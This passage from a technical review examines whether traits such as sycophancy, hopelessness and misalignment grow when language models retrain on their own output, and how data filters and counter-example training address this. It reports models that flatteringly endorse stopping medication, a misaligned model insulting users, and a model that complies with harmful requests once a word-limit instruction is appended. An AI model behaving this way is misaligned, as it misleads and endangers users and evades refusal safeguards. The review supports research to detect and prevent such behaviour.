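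A second set of experiments simulated what might happen as model-written text enters pretraining data. The models continued neutral opening lines such as "Teenager wins national science competition" instead of answering questions, and their successors trained on the resulting documents. Across four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Five of these runs concerned bliss, five concerned Nvidia and two concerned misalignment. One misaligned model wrote short, contemptuous sentences such as "You're just a waste of space." Hostility was not one of the seven traits, and this was the closest the experiments came to showing it grow.

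#### Repeating the runs that had grown

Roe and colleagues then repeated SFT runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds. In some repetitions they kept the original first model, and in others they also retrained it:

| Trait | Grew again, same first model | Grew again, first model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
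| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, each round continuing from the last model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In the researchers' two example cases, growth recurred in 0 of 10 repetitions for "lucky" and 5 of 10 for sycophancy. None of the other 30 sycophancy repetitions, in three further settings, showed growth. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers chose which runs to repeat from those that had already shown growth.

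The repetitions that kept the original first model are the better test of growth, and in those hopelessness grew more often than not. It almost never grew when the first model was retrained, but a retrained first model often never acquired the trait, which left the chain with nothing to amplify. This happened because the number of seed examples was close to the threshold for acquiring the trait. Going from 14 to 16 examples, for instance, moved a model from slight hopelessness to a great deal of it.

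#### What growth did to the answers

Models in which a trait grew usually became less coherent. The lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but good-luck emojis, such as clovers. After its hopelessness had grown, Llama 3.3 70B answered everyday questions by repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues consider this loss of coherence a natural protection, because an incoherent model is not much use and a developer would notice the problem.

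Incoherence protects least against sycophancy, one of the traits that matter most in dialogue data. The models that became more sycophantic repeated their phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they endorsed plans such as stopping a course of medication or using essential oils instead of having surgery. A developer who checks only whether the answers read well could miss this growth.

### Why preference training can make a trait grow

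The DPO experiments gave a different result. In each round, the newest model wrote the chosen responses, the initial model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the newest model. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model's replies, a preference they assumed and did not measure in real users.

In Qwen3 4B, bliss grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, while misalignment hardly rose. The lucky trait rose or held steady in most settings and reached an extreme level in some runs. The paper's DPO results do not include sycophancy, although its discussion describes it as a natural candidate for this kind of growth. The traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the initial model.

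When each round restarted from the initial model, most of the growth disappeared. The exception was the setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, where the score stopped rising after the second round.

A toy calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let $e_j$ be how much stronger the trait is in model $j$ than in the initial model, measured in log-odds. The chosen and rejected responses then differ by $e_{j-1}$. Suppose a round of DPO adds $k$ times this difference to the model from which training starts:

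$$\text{continuing: } e_j = e_{j-1} + k\,e_{j-1} = (1+k)\,e_{j-1}$$

$$\text{restarting: } e_j = 0 + k\,e_{j-1}$$

With $k = 0.3$, an initial excess of 1 grows to 3.7 after five rounds of continuing but shrinks to 0.002 after five restarts. SFT lacks this push because it trains a student only to match its predecessor.

The calculation also suggests that restarting shrinks the trait only if $k$ is below 1. Longer or more forceful training raises $k$, which would fit the one exception. If training reached the ideal solution of the DPO objective, $k$ would be $1/\beta$. Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ up to 0.4, so their $k$ would have been at least 2.5. Their models stayed far from that solution because each round trained them only briefly, on at most 600 pairs. Restarting may not be enough for a developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of pairs. Restarting also discards any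 useful improvements from earlier rounds.

Growth was reliable only in chains that combined continued training with a preference for the newer model's output. Continued training alone was not enough. Under SFT, hopelessness grew about as often in chains that restarted as in chains that continued, and Qwen3 4B showed no significant growth when it kept training on its own documents without a restart.

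The growth in DPO runs was also harder to notice. The judge's coherence ratings stayed fairly high in most of them, though the sentences became very short. One model that had become more blissful told users, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." A person might find one such answer comforting and see the problem only after reading twenty.

Ren and colleagues found a similar increase in reply length. They continually trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on its own responses, which another model, the judge, ranked by helpfulness. The replies kept getting longer during training. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the replies stayed helpful. Nobody had planted this trait, and the judge's helpfulness rankings were enough to drive the increase.

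### Evidence that biases do grow

Other studies found growth without a preference for the newest model. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on political text it had written. Its continuations of test sentences became steadily more right-leaning. They tried three remedies for the general deterioration that such training causes, and the political bias grew even when a remedy worked.

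In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a bias grew over ten generations when the chain began from a biased model and training gave some examples more weight than others. It did not grow when the chain began from the true distribution and training weighted every example equally. They conclude that in the second case nothing pushes the distribution in one direction.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on real professional biographies, then repeatedly on biographies the model had written. They measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's occupations, such as whether it missed more male nurses than female ones. They report that this gap grew whether each round of training started afresh or continued from the previous round's model.

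The detailed results for continued training are less uniform. When the model completed the opening words of real biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. Training on the real biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2, so some of the bias came from human text.

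Proskurina and colleagues argue that the bias grows before the usual signs of deterioration appear. The first round with completed biographies supports this, as the gap score rose by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. By the fifth round, however, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1 to 32.1 per cent. In the other version it fell to 24.6 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers also cite the model's improvement at predicting its training text, but this is misleading because the model had written that text itself and the text was probably becoming easier to predict.

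*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own writing, grew as models repeatedly revised their own work. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to ten rounds. Their ratings of their own work rose much faster than its actual quality. No model's parameters changed, so this is not evidence about successive generations. But many training loops use a model to judge its own output, and a judge that increasingly overrates its own style could make that style more pronounced.

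People may also be part of the loop. According to Roe and colleagues, the value lock-in argument of Qiu and colleagues (2025) is that a model's beliefs influence its users, whose changed beliefs then enter the data for future models. Qiu and colleagues supported this with observations of past model updates and a simulation in which models learned from their prompts. If they are right, this influence could produce the steady preference assumed in the DPO experiments. For instance, a user who has grown used to constant praise might rate an ordinary reply as cold.

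### Why the studies disagree

The studies repeated different things, often with very different models:

| Study | Models | What the loop repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, SFT and documents | 1 to 70 billion parameters | imitation of text with a planted trait | mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Qwen3 4B | preference for the newest model, with continued training | growth in most of the traits tested |
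| Ren and colleagues, DPO | Llama 2 7B | preference for replies a judge found helpful | longer replies |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | imitation of its own political text | growing right-leaning bias |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | imitation of its own biographies | growth, not always steady |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini | revision of its own answers, without training | growing self-preference |

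Model size may help explain growth under plain imitation, since the two studies that found it used very small models, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The document experiments by Roe and colleagues included a model with one billion parameters, and growth was rare there too.

The origin of the trait probably matters more. Political and gender bias were present in the models from pretraining, whereas Roe and colleagues planted traits in the first model and started each later round from a model without them. Both sets of results fit iterated learning theory, according to which a chain should strengthen tendencies its learners already have and lose those they lack. Models without the planted trait already scored about 20 out of 100 for sycophancy, so extreme flattery planted in the first model should fade towards that level. A mild readiness to agree, which assistants already have,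 might persist or grow.

Selection explains another part of the disagreement. Roe and colleagues used SFT and passed on the models' answers without a judge to favour the most flattering ones. In the DPO studies, training moved the model towards the preferred response in each pair. Real developers nearly always select or rank their data in some way, so the chains without selection are less realistic. But real developers also don't train a model only on what its predecessor wrote.

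### Losing variety and gaining a trait

A model trained repeatedly on its own output can also lose variety and eventually produce nonsense, which researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studies chains in which each model's output completely replaces the previous training data. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) describes the loss as beginning with rare content, because a model seldom produces it and its successor therefore sees even less of it.

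Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only estimates an average from $n$ examples and then generates $n$ new examples around its estimate. Every batch adds a random error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after $g$ generations the variance is

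$$g\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the batches accumulate, the batch from generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. It moves the estimate by $1/i$ of its own error, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10 times that of a single batch if each generation's data replace the last, and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. The second figure stays below 1.65 however long the loop runs. Vu and colleagues think that developers of large models do something in between, keeping a mixture of old and new data but training on a sample of it to limit the cost of training.

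Lost variety is different from a growing trait. Suppose one reply in 100 contains a polite refusal to agree. A random sample of 100 replies will contain no refusals 37 per cent of the time, and a student that only copies that sample would never refuse. In other chains, chance makes refusals more common. The average refusal rate over many chains stays at 1 per cent, although each chain becomes less varied. When a trait grows, a prior or a judge that favours one direction moves the average itself.

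Chance loss and selection can look the same in one company's models. If disagreement is rare in the training data and chance removes it, the next model becomes more sycophantic even though nobody selected for flattery. Examples of disagreement can be very rare, as they were in Olmo 3's preference data. Accumulating real data helps in this case because the original examples stay in the training set.

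Accumulating real and synthetic data helps less against a trait that some part of the loop favours. Wang and colleagues found that accumulation did not stop GPT-2's political bias from growing. Real data can dilute a trait only if they contain less of it than the model-written data, and real conversations also contain plenty of flattery.

Collapse can follow an initial improvement. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, restarting from the base model each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose for three generations to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. It also rose and fell when the first texts were perfectly regular. Keeping the 70 per cent of each generation's texts that another model rated best prevented the fall, but keeping a random 70 per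 cent did not. Stopping after three generations would have shown an improvement, which is a reason for caution about the five rounds run by Proskurina and colleagues.

Companies also train on text from each other's models. Vu and colleagues found that models can gain from this, because another model's output may cover things missing from their own data, but that the models also become more alike. If several popular assistants share a habit of flattery, a developer should not expect to remove it by mixing their outputs.

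### From single answers to whole conversations

Roe and colleagues used single questions and single answers in all their SFT and DPO chains. They tested sycophancy by asking for views on bad plans, such as drinking only beer instead of water. No user argued, insisted or became angry. The models in the other retraining studies also did not write both sides of a conversation.

In self-play, the simulated user can also change from one generation to the next. The loss is usually computed only on the assistant's turns, but the same parameters also produce the user's turns. A model that has learned to be a more agreeable assistant may therefore play a more agreeable user in the next round. Its dialogues would contain fewer objections, and its successor would get less practice handling them. A developer can prevent this by using one fixed, separate model to simulate the user in every round.

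A single-turn test could also miss growth that appears in long conversations. In the earlier toy calculation of drift within a conversation, each turn multiplied the intensity of a tendency by $a$ and added a fixed amount $b$, so the intensity settled at $b/(1-a)$. Suppose a round of training raises $a$ from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves $b$ at 1. Starting from zero, the first reply has an intensity of 1 in both models, and the second has 1.8 in the older model and 1.9 in the newer one. But the intensity eventually settles at 5 in the older model and 10 in the newer one. A student trained on the late turns would learn from replies twice as intense, while a test of first replies would show no change.

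## How dialogues are filtered, and what filtering removes

Developers rarely train on every dialogue a model has written. They first discard the ones that look bad, with filters that range from simple rules about wording to estimates of how each example would change the student's parameters:

| Filter | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | the text | keep or discard |
| Deduplication | a numerical summary of each dialogue | keep, or discard as a near-copy |
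| Model judge | the dialogue and written criteria | a verdict or a score |
| Reward model | a conversation and a reply | a prediction of how much people would like the reply |
| Probe | a model's activations on the dialogue | a score for one trait |
| Persona vector | activations on the training reply, usually compared with the model's own reply | how much more of the trait the training reply has |
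| Influence function | gradients for the example and for the behaviour | the example's estimated effect on the behaviour |

### Rules and deduplication

Rules work best on flaws with fixed wording, such as the excessive thanks that the makers of UltraChat removed, but they are a poor guide to overall quality. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, selected 10,000 dialogues from the *Baize* set in several ways and fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on each selection. The selection made with rules about very short answers, repetition and variety of vocabulary ranked slightly below a random one for both models, averaged over 12 measures of conversation quality.

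For deduplication, the same researchers turned each user message into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each dialogue and sorted the dialogues into 1,000 groups by topic. Within a group, they repeatedly picked the dialogue with the highest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}r_i$$

where $s_i$ is the dialogue's similarity to the centre of the group and $r_i$ is its similarity to the closest dialogue already picked. This keeps one common kind of request from dominating the data. They left out the assistant's replies because these contain stylistic noise, but flattery is part of that style. Two dialogues on different subjects that praise the user in the same words would not count as duplicates.

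### Judges and reward models

A model judge applies whatever criteria the developer writes down. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *ToolMind Technical Report*, gave a judge a dialogue and a list of the software tools the assistant could use. The judge had to answer 1 or 0, based on whether the dialogue was coherent, logically sound, consistent in its roles and accurate in its use of tools. A dialogue in which the assistant praised the user in every message could pass, because none of the criteria concerned praise.

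A reward model needs no written criteria because it learns from people's choices. But it may also learn to reward agreement, as Shapira and colleagues found on a sizeable minority of prompts.

Asking a judge the same question many times measures its consistency but not its accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues make this point, so they also compared their judge with people. It agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with one another. This suggests that the judge reflects general preferences, but the comparison would not reveal a bias toward flattery that the judge and the people share.

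A judge cannot find some traits in the data that passes them on. Anthropic reports that in the subliminal learning experiments, model classifiers could not reliably detect these traits, and researchers who read many of the examples found no sign of them either.

### Why scoring each turn misses escalation

In an escalating conversation, every reply can be a small step from the message before it. Let $I_t$ be the strength of an accusation after turn $t$. A judge that compares each turn with the previous one responds to $I_t - I_{t-1}$, while a judge of the whole conversation can respond to the total:

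$$I_T - I_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (I_t - I_{t-1})$$

If a filter rejects only increases of two or more points, an accusation can grow by one point in each of eight turns, eight points in total, and every turn will pass.

Showing the judge the earlier conversation doesn't necessarily solve this. In their turn-level prompt, Yang, Le and colleagues give the judge the full history and ask whether the last reply is "semantically aligned with the previous dialogue". In the exchange about the unpaid £200, the reply that calls the sister a thief fits the previous dialogue because the user has just called her one.

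Some failures occur only across several turns. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a team lead who suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. If the assistant calls the delay deliberate, it may be making a poor first judgement or abandoning a correct one because the user insisted, and only the earlier turns show which. Their judge therefore reads the whole transcript. It first gives the conversation a single score for sycophancy, and in a second pass lists the rules the assistant broke. The second pass cannot change the score, so a conversation doesn't get a worse score just because the assistant broke more rules.

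Small failures can also accumulate. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) counted how many turns in a row an assistant had accepted a user's premises without challenge. Longer runs were associated with weaker safety interventions for deluded users ($r = -0.44$), but with slightly stronger ones for distressed users ($r = 0.26$). A filter that penalised every long run of agreement would therefore remove some good dialogues and keep some bad ones.

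Some evidence supports turn-level scores. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a judge scored each reply after seeing only the user message before it, and the averages closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. But an average doesn't show the order of the scores or whether the problem is concentrated in a few replies. Replies scored 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as four replies scored 2. The rubric also covered risks in mental health conversations, where a single reply can be plainly dangerous. The turn scores don't show how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply, a limitation noted in the paper.

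### Two pipelines that score whole dialogues

Li, Zhang and Ye followed deduplication with a score for each dialogue's structure. A model extracted the entities in every message, meaning the people, things and ideas it mentioned. For the answer at turn $t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{ent}_t = \frac{|E_t^A \cap E_{\le t}^Q|}{|E_t^A|} + \frac{|E_t^A \setminus E_{<t}^A|}{|E_t^A|}$$

Here $E_t^A$ is the set of entities in the answer, $E_{\le t}^Q$ the set in the user's messages so far, and $E_{<t}^A$ the set in earlier answers. The first term rewards staying on the user's subject, and the second rewards saying something new. The researchers removed dialogues whose answers often had the wrong form, such as general advice when the user had asked for steps. From the rest, they kept the dialogues in each group with the highest average score across their answers.

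The full method had an average rank of 1.25 out of ten for both Llama 3 and Qwen3, far ahead of methods that scored single turns and averaged the results. But reading the whole dialogue was not enough by itself. When a judge gave each dialogue a score from 1 to 10, the selection did worse than all three turn-based methods for Llama 3 and better than all three for Qwen3.

The study did not measure sycophancy, and the formula could favour it. Suppose the user has just introduced the word "thief", and it is the only entity the scorer finds in the assistant's reply. The word comes from the user and is new to the assistant's answers, so the reply scores 1 + 1 = 2, the maximum, for repeating the accusation. The method also did little to reduce contradictions, which probably include an assistant dropping an earlier position.

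Yang, Le and colleagues combined both kinds of judgement for model-written conversations about using software tools. A judge first discarded whole conversations that were incoherent or didn't achieve the user's goal. A second check covered every assistant turn in the remaining ones. Each turn that passed became a training example, with the earlier conversation as context and the loss computed on that turn alone. This turned 40,161 conversations into 163,180 examples.

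The student is never trained to produce a rejected turn, but the turn apparently stays in the context of later turns. This can be useful when an assistant gives in to a user and then corrects itself, because the student can learn from the correction, which would be lost if the whole conversation were discarded. But if the assistant never corrects itself, later replies that build on the concession may also pass the filter.

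The turn-level check helped on one test but not on another. Qwen3 8B scored 42.3 on τ-bench after training on the checked data and 35.3 without the check, a difference that came entirely from the airline tasks. On τ²-bench, a newer version of the test, it scored 38.9 with the check and 41.7 without. Both tests measure whether the assistant completes tasks, not how it treats the user.

### What a good judge leaves behind

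Take 100,000 dialogues of which 5 per cent are flawed. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of the flawed ones (its recall) and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). It removes 4,500 of the 5,000 flawed dialogues and 4,750 of the 95,000 good ones. That leaves 500 flawed dialogues among 90,750, or 0.55 per cent. In general, a flawed share $\pi$ becomes

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

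where $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Running the same judge again would probably help little, since it would tend to miss the same dialogues.

Slightly more than half of the rejected dialogues were good. If the judge mistakes heated conversations for bad ones, the good dialogues it rejects will include many in which the assistant stayed calm or politely disagreed, and the student needs those examples.

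The share of flawed dialogues has fallen by a factor of nine, but the trait in the student model may fall much less, because the dialogues that a judge misses are likely to be the subtly flawed ones. The experiments on wrong advice showed that these are not necessarily less harmful.

The dialogues that the judge correctly passes can also show slight traces of the trait, such as a teacher's habit of opening with a compliment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each flawed dialogue gives the student one unit of evidence that the assistant is a flatterer, and each other dialogue gives a tenth of a unit. Before filtering, 5,000 flawed dialogues and 95,000 others give 14,500 units in total. After filtering, 500 flawed dialogues and 90,250 others remain, and they give 9,525 units, a drop of only 34 per cent.

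### Filters that use a model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations instead of its words. Rosser and Lee (2026) built one for each trait they studied. They had Olmo 3 32B write some replies with a great deal of the trait and some with very little, then fitted a logistic regression to separate the two groups by their activations. The score of a training document $x$ is

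$$s(x) = \hat{w}^\top\big(h(x) - \mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the document's average activation, $\mu$ is the average over all documents and $\hat{w}$ is the direction that best separates the two groups. Since $h(x)$ averages over the whole document, a few hostile lines at the end of a long dialogue might hardly change the score.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Lambert, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The persona vector $v$ is the average activation when a model shows the trait minus the average when it does not. To screen a training reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, a developer also has the untrained model write its own reply $y'$ and calculates the projection difference:

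$$v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the average activation on a reply. A high value means the training reply has more of the trait than the model's own reply would have, so training on it should strengthen the trait. Lambert notes that this can catch examples that text-based judges miss.

In self-play, a model trains on dialogues it wrote itself, so $y$ and $y'$ come from the same source and the difference averages about zero, even when every reply flatters the user. The score correctly predicts that plain imitation will not make the model more flattering, but it doesn't detect flattery that was there from the start. Using $v^\top a(x,y)$ alone avoids this problem. It also takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to write replies.

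#### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour $\phi$ would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ shows how changing the parameters would affect the loss on the example, and $\nabla_\theta \phi$ shows how it would affect the behaviour. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Calculating its inverse exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

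Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that the usual version tends to find training examples that share words with a particular test answer, because it measures the behaviour on that answer. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the most influential topics included legal terms and tax relief. When they instead let $\phi$ be the strength of a persona vector in the model's activations, the most influential topics included crime and conspiracy theories.

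One study tested four ranking methods on datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced both "evil" behaviour and sycophancy. The study's own method worked best. Ranking by the persona vector alone was about 20 times faster, taking 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of nearly 20 minutes, but it sometimes failed completely when the flaw in the data did not resemble the trait. For example, it did not always identify which flawed mathematics solutions would make a model "evil".

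The persona vector did better on a set of real conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2 7B on all of them raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the safest 5 per cent also gave 67 for following instructions but only 0.8 for evil. Evil scores were low throughout, so the 95 per cent cut in data is more impressive than the gain in safety.

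### A known bad source and a broad habit

Rosser and Lee compared several of these filters first on data with a known flaw and then on ordinary training data. For the first test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless dialogues from UltraChat. Each method ranked the examples, and the researchers removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model:

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
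|---|---|---|
| no removal | none | 18.7% |
| random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| change in activations during training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge left 163 risky examples among the remaining 6,000, and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers in the test. So filtering can remove a trait even if a small share of bad examples remains, at least when the trait comes from one recognisable source. Influence functions removed more bad examples than the activation method did but reduced misalignment less, so the number removed was not all that mattered.

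For the second test, the researchers used a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's SFT, training the 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 documents with LoRA. They chose seven habits that this training strengthened: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, giving politically liberal answers, giving answers friendly to China's government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of documents that a filter ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared it with a model trained after documents were removed at random.

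Filtering did not significantly outperform random removal for any habit except refusal. One probe seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the model retrained after that filtering had barely learned to act as an assistant. The habit closest to sycophancy was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 50 of the documents (0.2 per cent) contained such wording, yet removing 2,500 documents did not make the model say it less often.

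The judge was prompted to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging, which may have kept it from ranking the most literal examples first. But the other methods had no such instruction and did no better.

Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, also produced most of the habits. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker after this narrow training, and refusal did not increase. When Rosser and Lee added the documents their filters ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal came back. This is good evidence that the model learned refusal from particular documents.

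#### Was the assistant there before fine-tuning?

Rosser and Lee think that most of these habits belong to an assistant character that the model had already learned, and that SFT mainly makes the model play this character more consistently. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through mid-training on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, some of which come from the same collection as the SFT data. If almost any chat data can bring out the character, deleting the documents that show one of its habits will not remove the habit.

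Before SFT, only 14.5 per cent of the model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 49 per cent after the cheap SFT. When the researchers compared only usable answers, or began the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", much of the difference between the two models disappeared. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, refusal and validation of feelings, so SFT probably did teach these. The explanation therefore does not cover validation of feelings, which filtering did not remove even though SFT seems to have taught it. Rosser and Lee also suggest that the SFT data may teach the habit through faint signals in many documents, which fits this case better.

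They also repeated the test for two habits on a version of the model that had not been through mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for validation of feelings, which is what we would expect if mid-training had supplied part of the character.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the explanation could also apply to sycophancy, which was not one of the seven habits. The directions for evil and sycophantic behaviour changed the most during early pretraining and continued to be refined later. By the last pretrained checkpoint, these two traits appeared in the model's text more often than the others studied. Filtering only the SFT data is too late to prevent a model from learning what sycophancy is.

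One reader of the study interpreted the result differently, as the same effect reported in *Phantom Transfer*, and suggested that the features which select a character are spread through the text in ways people can't interpret. Someone on the researchers' side replied that they thought phantom transfer was more likely caused by very subtle differences in meaning, which an expert could still find by reading the documents closely enough.

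Another reader questioned the result for bold text. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from training documents and found no reduction in the share of answers with bold text. In the reader's quick replication, removing them from the right documents, and not only from the coding data, did reduce the share. The reader also could not reproduce the rise in bold text from 29 to 96 per cent, because the model already used it in 69 per cent of answers before SFT. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and that the test questions may have differed. If the replication is correct, bold text is easier to remove than Rosser and Lee thought, but the higher starting figure supports their view that much of an assistant's style exists before SFT.

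### A harmful behaviour that filtering reduced

Filtering worked much better on a flaw that DPO had introduced into Olmo 2 7B, an earlier model in the family. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that the model refused certain harmful requests unless the user added an instruction about format. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95 per cent of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". After SFT alone, the model had refused both versions.

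To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied. They subtracted the activations for the SFT model's refusal from those for the DPO model's answer and averaged the results into one vector. For each preference pair in the training data, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the vector:

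$$\mathrm{score} = \cos\big(\bar{a}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{SFT}},\; a_{\mathrm{chosen}} - a_{\mathrm{rejected}}\big)$$

In one of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent, without a noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction following. Ranking with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a model judge. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

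Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty models had written the responses, and dropping every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent. This fits what Google DeepMind found for SFT, where replacing the teacher's answers removed traits that remained after deleting prompts. However, each ranking method picked a different four models, so it isn't clear that those four were the source of the harmful answers.

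Xiao and Aranguri reduced failures to refuse, and refusal was also the only habit that Rosser and Lee could filter. In both cases, the data contained documents that recognisably showed an assistant refusing or complying. Olmo 3's preference data had almost no such documents for sycophancy, which may be why Blank and colleagues could not filter it out.

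## Other ways to stop a trait from being learned

Deleting dialogues works badly when almost every dialogue carries a little of the trait. Developers can instead add dialogues that show the opposite behaviour, or repair the faulty turns. They can also leave the dialogues as they are and change the instructions that go with them during training.

### Counter-example dialogues

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They used a template to add an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, regardless of whether it was true. The target answer was always correct. They mixed five parts of this data with one part ordinary instruction data and briefly fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM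 models on the mixture.

They then asked survey questions with no correct answer, for example about politics, and measured how often the model chose the view the user had just stated. This share fell by 4.7 to 10.0 per cent (apparently percentage points), depending on the model. All the training claims had correct answers, so the effect carried over to a different kind of question. The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, began to agree with every such sum.

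Each model trained only on claims that it had judged correctly when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't judge whether a claim is true, the correct answers seem to agree and disagree with the user at random. A 62-billion-parameter model trained without this filter behaved erratically. The method therefore needs claims whose truth the developer knows and the student model can judge, which rules out questions such as why somebody's sister has not repaid a loan.

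Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, applied the idea to short conversations and called the method Pressure-Tune. The assistant first answers a science question correctly. The user then rejects this answer in a stock message and proposes a wrong option, which the researchers picked at random. OpenAI's o3 model, given the correct answer in its prompt, wrote the final turn, which explains why the user's option is wrong and repeats the original answer. The training set contained 11,190 of these dialogues.

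Llama 3 8B resisted wrong suggestions in 0.7 per cent of test conversations before this training and 60.3 per cent after. For Qwen2.5 3B, the rate rose from 29.6 to 85.3 per cent. Accuracy without pressure stayed about the same in most models, although it fell from 80.3 to 76.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues say their models remain open to valid corrections, but the sycophancy tests they report contain only wrong suggestions, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

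### When a model stops listening

Counter-examples can teach a model to ignore users who are right. When a user asserts a claim $C$, an event written as $u$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(C \mid u)}{P(\neg C \mid u)} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} + \log\frac{P(u \mid C)}{P(u \mid \neg C)}$$

The last term is the weight that the user's claim deserves. If users are twice as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, the term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. In the data by Wei and colleagues, the professor's opinion was unrelated to the truth, so the term is zero and the best policy is to ignore the professor. In Pressure-Tune, the user who objects is always wrong, so a student can do perfectly by never changing its answer.

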